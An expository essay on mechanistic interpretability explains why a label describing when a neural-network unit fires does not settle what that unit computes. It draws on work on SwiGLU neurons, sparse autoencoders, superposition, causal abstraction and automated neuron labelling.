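# What a unit in a neural network fires on, and what it computes

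## Background: units, firing and the idea of a single meaning

A trained neural network is stored as a very long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers what the network computes. They usually start by picking out parts to interpret. A *unit* is any one of these parts, from a single neuron to a whole sub-network. On each input, a unit has a number called its *activation*, and the unit *fires* when this number is far from zero. To find out what a unit is for, researchers usually run a large body of text or images through the network, collect the inputs on which the unit fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person or a language model then writes a *label* for the unit, which is a few words of ordinary language such as "chemistry" or "fronts of cars".

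A label of this kind describes when the unit fires, not what it does in the network's computation. Readers easily confuse the two, and the difference is hard to see without some technical background.

### The residual stream and the next token

Most of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in the way that later work on units builds on. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers representing the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the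 outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. They alternate with MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers), which work on each position separately and contain the neurons.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Because everything up to this point is addition, one can work out what a single contribution does. If a unit adds a vector v to the stream, the logit of a token t changes by v·U, where U is t's unembedding vector. A rise of 2 multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e², or about 7.4. (This ignores normalisation, the rescaling that the stream undergoes before each layer reads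 it.)

That sum covers only the direct route. Later layers read the same stream, so a vector added at layer 5 may matter only because a neuron in layer 20 responds to it. What a layer adds also stays in the stream until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons remove information by reading it in and writing out its negative.

### One neuron in full

In early transformers a neuron took one dot product with the stream and passed it through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed gated versions, and one of them, SwiGLU, is now in Llama, OLMo and many other language models. A SwiGLU neuron has three vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. With x for the stream, the neuron's activation is

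a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the neuron adds a·w to the stream. The dot products measure how far the stream points along g and along u. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. So when g·x is large and positive the gate is open and u·x passes through, multiplied; when g·x is negative, little gets through.

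The vector w is the same on every input and only the number multiplying it changes, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a fixed push in one direction that the context switches on. The neuron's *input side* is g and u, along with the contexts that make it fire. Its *output side* is w, along with whatever the rest of the network does with w.

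The formula allows any relation between the direction a neuron reads and the direction w that it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons by this relation. Its running example is a neuron that detects when the stream points towards "review" as the next word. If w points the same way, the neuron strengthens that prediction (enrichment). If w points the opposite way, the neuron weakens it (depletion). If w is at right angles to the direction the neuron reads, the neuron writes something else. Three neurons that differ in this way could still fire on much the same texts.

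Gating adds a complication that ReLU neurons do not have. The activation can be negative, and then the neuron subtracts w. Taking 2 and 3 as sizes for the two dot products gives these four cases:

| g·x | u·x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | +5.28 | adds w strongly |
| +2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts w strongly |
| −2 | +3 | −0.72 | subtracts w weakly |
| −2 | −3 | +0.72 | adds w weakly |

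The small values in the last two rows are not always negligible. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that lists a neuron's strongest examples separately for each of the four cases, and tries it on a neuron in the final layer of the language model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector lines up with the unembedding of "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Over a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the activations had an open gate and a negative u·x, so the neuron usually made "again" less likely. The strongest of these activations came before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". In 17.34% of cases both dot products were negative, and the strongest examples there did concern "again". For instance, the neuron fired on "once", where "again" is a natural next word. The largest positive activations occurred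 when both dot products were positive, but Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in that case, where the top two examples were the word "door" and the end of "volcanoes". The common practice of collecting the largest positive activations would have turned up only examples from that case.

### Features and experts

Two other kinds of unit come up constantly. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a very small transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Call the list of those 512 activations x. The encoder computes a new and usually longer list of numbers,

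f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets and each d is a learned direction of length one. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the f's. The penalty drives most of them to zero on any given input, so the autoencoder has to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Each direction, with its own activation f, is a *feature*, and the whole stock is a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion such lists and made dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features; they studied one of 4,096 in detail.

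Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a feature as a pair of vectors, one in the encoder that determines whether the feature fires and one in the decoder that determines what it writes. The language model runs without the autoencoder, so a feature's decoder vector enters the model's computation only when a researcher replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, or adds or removes that vector's direction. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

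The other kind of unit, the *expert*, is part of the model itself. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, several parallel MLPs, the experts, replace the single MLP. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert from the stream and selects the few experts with the highest scores. It turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the example in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses 4 experts per layer for each token. As *AIMER* (2026) explains, the compute needed to process a token depends on the number of experts in use, while the model's capacity grows with the total number of experts.

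Each expert has its own gate, input and output matrices (*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, 2026), and therefore its own neurons. If the router doesn't select an expert, a neuron inside it adds nothing, whatever its dot products would have been. Some researchers label whole experts instead of neurons, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that this is a better way to interpret mixture-of-experts models. In this sense, an expert fires when the router selects it. But an expert's output is the sum of many neurons' outputs and can point in many directions, so knowing that an expert fired tells us less about its output than we would learn about a neuron's output from knowing that the neuron fired.

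### From polysemantic neurons to learned dictionaries

The wish for units with one meaning came out of work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found many that seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Another neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they looked at images optimised to make the neuron fire. They found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things *polysemantic*. A unit with a single meaning is *monosemantic*.

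Polysemantic neurons are a nuisance for anyone who wants to trace a computation. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection stands for 25 possible relations, and the weight between them does not separate these. Olah and colleagues also described a neuron that detected cars, and whose signal the next layer seemed to spread over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They took this to be a way of saving neurons: as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can tell the two apart. Their name for it was *superposition*. (Both examples are now in dispute: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in 2026 that the original reading of them was a mistake.)

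*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. For example, five concepts can be represented in a plane by five arrows of length one, spaced evenly around a circle. Each arrow's dot product is 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. To measure how strongly a concept is present, we add up the arrows of all the concepts present, take the dot product of the sum with that concept's arrow, subtract 0.31 and set negative results to zero. If one concept is present at strength 1, its reading is 0.69 and the other four readings are zero, so two dimensions can represent five concepts. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, both readings are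 zero, and the absent concept between them has a reading of 0.31. The scheme therefore depends on concepts being sparse, meaning that they are rarely present at the same time.

To test whether training produces such arrangements on its own, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial concepts into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. With a ReLU at the output and sparse concepts, the network stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of them in opposite directions. This shows that superposition can happen, but they call it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks. One reason to expect crowding there is that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many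 neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

If the hypothesis is right, neurons are the wrong place to look for single meanings. Researchers could instead train networks without superposition, or untangle ordinary networks after training. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only the first concept, the model can predict the next token with certainty in a quarter of cases and must split its probability among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two of the concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2,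 about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one of several possible explanations for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives three more, the simplest being that concepts may lie along directions that do not overlap but also do not line up with neurons.

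The remaining option was untangling, or dictionary learning, and from 2023 the sparse autoencoder became the usual tool for it. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to older methods partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use. The approach is still widely used. In 2026, for example, Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of models, offers autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. But the case against neurons has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that whether a unit is judged monosemantic or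 polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

### What a label leaves open

Whether a unit seems to have a single meaning can also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". Its activations are negative, so it does this by subtracting its output vector. The automatic label for when it fires does not mention "John".

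Bricken and colleagues said in 2023 that a good decomposition needs a description of when each feature is active and an account of its effects on later layers that is consistent with that description. In practice, the description is much easier to get, and it is what most labels record.

Suppose a unit fires on passages about chemistry and on little else, and is labeled "chemistry". It may detect the subject in whatever words a text uses, or it may detect a single word that is common in chemistry, such as "solvent", and fail to fire on a chemistry text without it. The label also doesn't specify how the unit affects the output. The unit may raise the logits of chemical names or lower them, perhaps because earlier layers have made those names too likely. What the unit detects and how it affects the output are independent, so a detector of the word "solvent" could help keep the model from naming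 a chemical too soon. The label is accurate in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

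## Why a firing pattern does not settle what is computed

A firing pattern is a list of inputs and the unit's activation on each. This list does not determine what the unit does, for three reasons. First, two properties of the inputs may occur together so often that the list fits either one. Second, two units may fire on the same inputs but write different things to the residual stream. Third, later layers may use what a unit writes in several ways, or not at all.

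### From firing to function

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages of text, 100 of them about chemistry. The word "solvent" appears in 90 of the chemistry passages and in 10 of the others, which are about companies that can pay their debts. A unit that detects only this word fires on those 100 passages. As a chemistry detector, it has a precision of 0.9 (the share of its firings that are correct) and a recall of 0.9 (the share of chemistry passages it fires on). Most people would accept the label "chemistry" on these figures. Someone who checks the label by reading ten of the passages the unit fires on, drawn at random, has about a one in three chance of seeing only chemistry passages.

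A perfect detector of the subject would differ from this unit on only 20 of the 1,000 passages: the ten on chemistry that lack the word and the ten on debts that contain it. Only those 20 can show whether the unit detects the subject or the word. More text helps only if it contains more such cases. If the word appeared in every chemistry passage and nowhere else, no amount of text could settle the question. The same doubt applies to features that fire when a model reasons through a problem, since they may respond only to words like "therefore".

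Suppose that two neurons both have an activation of 3.0 on exactly the same passages and stay near zero on everything else, so any label that fits one also fits the other. For each unit of activation, the first neuron adds 0.5 to the logits of element names such as "sodium", and the second subtracts 0.5. On these passages, the first therefore raises those logits by 1.5 and the second lowers them by 1.5. The first neuron multiplies the odds of an element name against any other token by e^1.5, about 4.5, and the second multiplies them by e^(−1.5), about 0.22. If element names together had a 10% chance of coming next, the first neuron would raise that to about 33% and the second would cut it to about 2.4%.

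Later layers can add to this direct effect or cancel it. A later neuron might read the direction that the first neuron writes and cancel the 1.5 logits, leaving the first neuron with no net effect on element names. Or later layers might use the same vector as evidence of technical writing and lower the logits of slang. The first neuron's firing pattern and output vector would be the same in both cases, because only other parts of the network differ.

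In a loose sense of "represent", all of these units represent chemistry. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this sense, in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, whether or not that information influences behaviour. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) follows the philosopher Fred Dretske in separating this from a stricter sense, in which the state must also play a role in the system that depends on its content. A state can correlate strongly with something in the world without playing such a role. Firing patterns are evidence of correlation, but many labels are worded as if they described a role.

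### Five tests for a single meaning

The word "monosemantic" has the same ambiguity. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes five criteria that researchers use for it, and points out that a unit can meet one and fail another. This table gives examples, all invented except the "John" neuron, which is the Llama neuron described earlier.

| Criterion | A unit that passes | A criterion that the same unit fails |
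|---|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Fires on 20 of the 100 chemistry passages, all about batteries | Reliable detection: its recall for chemistry is 0.2 |
| It reliably detects a concept | Detects chemistry without error; one later circuit uses this to predict element names, another to avoid slang | Single causal role, if each use counts as a role |
| It has a short description | Fires on dogs, at different strengths for different breeds, and later layers use the difference | Indivisibility: it splits into breeds |
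| It plays a single causal role | Promotes "John" after texts on a password cracker and on a Gospel | Coherent inputs |
| It cannot be split further | Fires on 40 unrelated tokens, which all later layers treat alike | Short description: only the full list will do |

Many current measures concern only the input side. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) gives an autoencoder feature a high score if the images that activate it also activate many of the same other features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much better a proposed explanation of a feature predicts its activations on new examples than an uninformed guess would. Reversing the direction that the feature writes would change neither score. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, requires a short description. A language model rates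 from 1 to 5 how clearly a list of concepts points to one theme, then names the theme in at most five words.

Even measures based only on inputs can disagree about how polysemantic a model is. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates image classifiers that pass their decisions through a layer of concepts. One of its scores depends on how much a vision-language model's descriptions vary across the image patches that most strongly activate a concept. By that score, all the classifiers were polysemantic. Another score counts a concept as polysemantic if its images fall into several visually distinct groups, and by that score two classifiers built on sparse autoencoders had clearly fewer polysemantic concepts than the rest. *CBM-Bench* also warns that a concept can look stable across images and still combine several meanings.

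*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* addresses such disagreements by sorting the criteria into different roles. Some provide evidence, never conclusive, that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand, and the short-description criterion seems to belong with these. Only two are constitutive, meaning that they define what it is to be monosemantic: the unit must correspond to exactly one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes, and breaking the unit into smaller parts must not give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, the "solvent" detector's score of 0.9 is only evidence, and judging the claim requires knowing what it takes for a unit to correspond to a variable.

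### Matching a unit to a variable

The theory of *causal abstraction* defines exactly when an algorithm describes what a network computes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know every causal fact about a network, because they have all the weights, but they lack a simple algorithm that is faithful to those facts. The theory pairs each variable of a proposed algorithm with a part of the network, and adds a rule for translating that part's activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a faithful simplification if changing the part always has the same effect in the network as changing the variable has in the algorithm.

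Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small case. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results. They show that a small network with hand-picked weights implements it. If x₃ and x₄ are the objects in the second pair, each coded as 0 or 1, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute

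ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

One neuron fires on the pair (1, 0), the other on (0, 1), and both are zero when the objects match. The algorithm's variable "the second pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together. Its value is yes when their activations are equal and no when they differ.

An *interchange intervention* tests this pairing. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the two neurons. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces the two neurons' activations with the recorded ones, and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so the network answers yes, and the second pair in the source is (1, 0). The swap sets the two activations to 1 and 0, and the network's answer changes to no. The algorithm's answer also changes to no, since it now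 has one matching pair and one that differs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures the degree of fit by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. At 100% the algorithm describes the network exactly, and below that it does so approximately, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. In the small network there are 16 combinations of base and source values for the second pair. Swapping both neurons gives agreement on all 16. Swapping only the neuron that fires on (1, 0) gives agreement on 11, or 69%, and with no swap the network and the algorithm still agree on 8. The label "fires when the second pair is (1, 0)" would therefore be perfectly accurate, even though the neuron is only one of the two that encode the variable.

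Interchange interventions test both what a unit writes and how later layers use it, because a swap has the predicted effect only if both match the algorithm. They are less useful for telling apart properties that occur together. The swapped activations come from real inputs, so if "solvent" and chemistry always occur together in the test passages, an algorithm with a variable for the word will get the same score as one with a variable for the subject.

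Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-made one. Geiger and others had earlier trained a network on the same task and looked for sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that this search failed, but that rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the algorithm. The units that matched its variables were directions across many neurons.

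Looking for directions as well as neurons gives researchers more ways to match a network to an algorithm, and if they have too many, a match is no longer good evidence of what the network computes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the translation between them may be any function. They also matched untrained language models, whose weights were still random, to an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The match was 100% accurate, even though an untrained model cannot do that task. A perfect score therefore supports a claim about the model only if the translation is restricted, for example to linear functions, and that restriction assumes something about how networks store information.

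Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived match counts as implementing the algorithm, but they deny that it explains much. They think a good explanation should predict what happens on untested inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down. A translation tailored to the tested inputs gives no reason to expect this.

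Under this theory, the claim that only two criteria are constitutive seems right as advice about what to look for. A unit with coherent inputs doesn't help us trace a computation if later layers cancel its output, but the "John" neuron does help, despite its odd mix of inputs. As a definition, though, the claim would change the meaning of "polysemantic", which Olah and colleagues applied to what a neuron responds to. It also alters one of the five criteria. A variable in an algorithm can feed several later steps and still be one variable, so the chemistry detector with two uses in the table would qualify.

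A unit is monosemantic only relative to an explanation that a researcher has chosen, because what counts as a single variable depends on that explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. If the bird had learned to peck only at crimson, "red" would be too broad. Similarly, a unit for dogs may be one variable in an explanation of why a model predicts "barked", but a mixture of several in an explanation of how it names breeds. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* allows for this with the phrase about a chosen level of detail.

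*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* asks what intervention a researcher is referring to when they claim that an attention head makes a model truthful, and where the boundaries of "truthfulness" lie. The researcher does choose the variables. But once they have fixed a variable, a translation and a set of inputs, the result of a swap does not depend on anyone's judgment. Several different choices may still pass the test, in which case it does not identify one of them as the true description.

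### When a unit represents a property

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) starts from the label, whereas causal abstraction starts from a whole algorithm. It sets out three conditions under which activations represent a property of the input. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property. Harding takes these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science, treats them more as building blocks for a theory than as a strict definition, and turns each into a test. The tests rely on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations.

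The information condition holds if a probe succeeds. The "solvent" detector easily meets this condition for chemistry. In the 1,000 passages, the uncertainty about whether a passage is on chemistry is 0.47 bits, and knowing whether the detector fires reduces it by 0.34 bits.

To test whether a system uses a property, a researcher edits the activations so that probes can no longer read the property from them, and checks whether the system does worse at its task. The edit must leave the predictions of probes for other properties unchanged. Harding illustrates why with a sentence in which the language model BERT has to fill in the verb: "The man with the children ___ at us." BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose an edit removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. BERT may have used that information, but the same activations may also hold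 the sentence's grammatical structure, and the preference could have disappeared because the edit garbled that structure.

This requirement is very hard to meet with a single unit. The unit's activation is one number, so any change to it alters the information about both chemistry and the word "solvent". Switching the detector off can therefore show that the model uses it, but not which property the model uses it for.

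The condition on misrepresentation can help here. Harding's test is to correct the activations on an input where the model goes wrong and see whether its output improves. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more likely grammatical.

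The "solvent" detector fires on a passage about a company that can pay its debts. If the model uses the activation as a sign of chemistry, the firing is an error, and setting the activation to zero should improve the model's predictions. If the model uses it as a sign of the word, the firing is not an error, and setting it to zero should leave the predictions the same or make them worse. The ten passages on debts already gave evidence about when the unit fires, and intervening on the unit in those passages also gives evidence about how the model uses it.

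*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition on information and a similar one on use, but drops the third condition, misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also rejects the idea that whether activations represent something depends on the task. Whether or not a theory of representation needs the possibility of error, it is useful for choosing a label, because two labels that fit almost the same inputs still differ in which firings would be mistakes.

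### Whether the computation divides into features

So far we have assumed that each unit has a role that could be stated separately, given good enough tests. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions this in the essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. One of Smith's examples is a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The count matters to the computation but does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a direction for such a counter, someone reading the texts on which it fires might find nothing in common among them, and would need to understand the surrounding procedure to say what the direction was.

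Smith also doubts that a unit's meaning is the same everywhere, and argues, adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found autoencoder features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Across the whole dataset, many of these features fired most strongly on something more specific. A label based on those strongest examples would have been accurate, but it would not have described what the features did in the circuit.

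Adding more features to an autoencoder may not reveal what the model computes. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine features, one for each combination. Each would have a clear label, such as "red circle", and would fire on exactly the images that fit it. But the nine features would not show that the model handles colour and shape separately, which is the main fact about the computation.

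Some of what a network does may not correspond to any feature. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, where a system behaves in accordance with a rule that no part of it explicitly represents. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured that move. Some number in the program will represent the preference, but there may be no unit that represents the reasons for it.

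These arguments mostly show what is possible. The noun features were observed, but only in a few small models. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) adds some broader evidence. In three models, combinations of learned directions matched meanings substantially better than the best single direction did. That fits Smith's view that a concept need not have its own unit, though it concerns what the directions respond to and not how the models use them. Smith grants that many interesting concepts do have their own directions and that current methods find them, but rejects the further claim that a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole computation. If Smith is right, a unit that is hard to label may still have a definite role in the computation.

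### Whether a reliable correlate is enough

Someone who labels units might reply that a label was only ever meant to predict when a unit will fire. If the label "chemistry" has a precision and recall of 0.9, people can use the unit to search texts or to monitor what a model is reading without needing to know how the unit works. They might add that no finite set of tests can rule out every rival description, so anyone who demands more than a reliable correlate has no clear point at which to stop testing.

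The reply is correct for finding chemistry passages in text like the original 1,000, but not when the text changes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 financial news passages are about chemistry, and that "solvent" appears in 9 of those and in 30 of the others. The word detector now fires on 39 passages, and its precision for chemistry falls from 0.9 to 0.23. A detector of the subject would have kept its precision. The user could not have predicted from the original figures which of the two would happen.

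A label based on a neuron's firing pattern can also mislead someone who acts on it. A developer who wants a model to mention fewer elements might switch off a "chemistry" neuron. If that neuron subtracts 0.5 logits from element names per unit of activation, switching it off when its activation is 3 multiplies their odds by about 4.5.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *Position*, which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They use a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the next, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, are on the top one. Evidence on one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. For example, if a researcher can predict from a layer's activations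 whether a model will refuse a harmful request, that shows only that refusal can be read from the layer. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, that shows an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows what change would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where the model complied. Automatic labels are on the lowest rung, because the evidence for them is that they predict when a feature fires on new text.

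Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim more than their methods support. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how they coded ordinary verbs. For instance, they coded "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, but an author who writes that a layer encodes something may intend only the weakest. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues call the mismatches potential gaps.

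They also address the objection that methods based on correlation often work. They reply that this success may not carry over to new conditions, citing probes that fail on unfamiliar data and edits to a model's knowledge that no longer hold when someone rephrases the question. Interventions also have limits, since several internal explanations can fit the same results unless further assumptions rule some out.

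It is true that testing has no natural end, because no evidence excludes every rival explanation. But a firing pattern lacks information that more firing data would not supply. A million more passages on which both chemistry neurons fire at 3.0 would not show which one adds to the logits of element names and which one subtracts from them, whereas their output vectors would show this immediately.

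## Evidence from the inputs that activate a unit

A label based on firing patterns can't establish what a unit does, but it should at least correctly describe when the unit fires. This isn't simple to check, because the result depends on the texts the researcher uses, the examples chosen from them, and the scoring formula.

### How researchers write and score a label

Usually, a researcher records the unit's activation on every token of a large body of text and keeps the passages where it is highest. A language model, the *explainer*, then reads these passages together with the activations and writes the label. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the explainer's task as explaining what the neuron fires on, so the label concerns the inputs that activate the unit. A language model then uses the label to predict the unit's activations on other text, and the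 researcher uses a formula to compare the predictions with the recorded values.

In *simulation scoring*, the predicting model reads the label and a passage and guesses the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations,

r = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (σₐσₛ),

where a stands for the true activations, s for the guesses, ā and s̄ for their averages, σₐ and σₛ for their standard deviations, and n for the number of tokens. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 3. The guesses 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 have a correlation of 1, since only the proportions matter. The guesses 0, 0, 5, 0 and 5, which have the right tokens but not the right strengths, score 0.92. If the guesses miss the strongest token and are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the score is 0.25.

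Cheaper methods use yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the model reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the unit fires on those tokens. Researchers often summarise the answers as the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 with its procedure would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

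A high score on any of these tests means the label predicts where the unit fires in text like the test text. None of the formulas includes the vector the unit writes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies that scored labels by simulation and only three that checked them against the model's output. It adds that simulation depends on a second model, which is also opaque, so a high score may partly reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns.

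Automatic labelling on this scale began with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then simulate the activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to a label and then revised it based on the neuron's activations.

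OpenAI also made clear that a good score would not establish what a neuron's firing does in the network. One neuron that fires on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, while another could add one to a count of sentences, and both would get the same label and score. OpenAI warned, too, that even a label with a high score might do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### The Arabic-script feature

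The most careful early case for a single unit came from Bricken and colleagues, who went well beyond a label score. In their one-layer model they found a feature that fires on the script in which people write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts this script in its own blocks, so they didn't need a language model to decide which text counted. For any string s they could estimate

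log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)),

which is high when s is much more likely in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

The first measure is specificity, the share of the feature's firings that are on Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Specificity is only 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where the activation is above 5.

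Sensitivity, the share of Arabic script on which the feature fires, was weaker. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but a second feature for the script fired on all five. Where a character takes up two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second, and another feature fires on the first. The correlation between the feature and the script was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. "Arabic script" is therefore an accurate label for several features that fire on different parts of the script, but it does not distinguish between them.

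Bricken and colleagues also checked that the feature was not just a single neuron. Among the top 20 examples for every neuron in the layer, they found Arabic script only once, in a neuron whose other examples were almost all English. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature fired on a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part, so looking only at neurons would have missed the feature.

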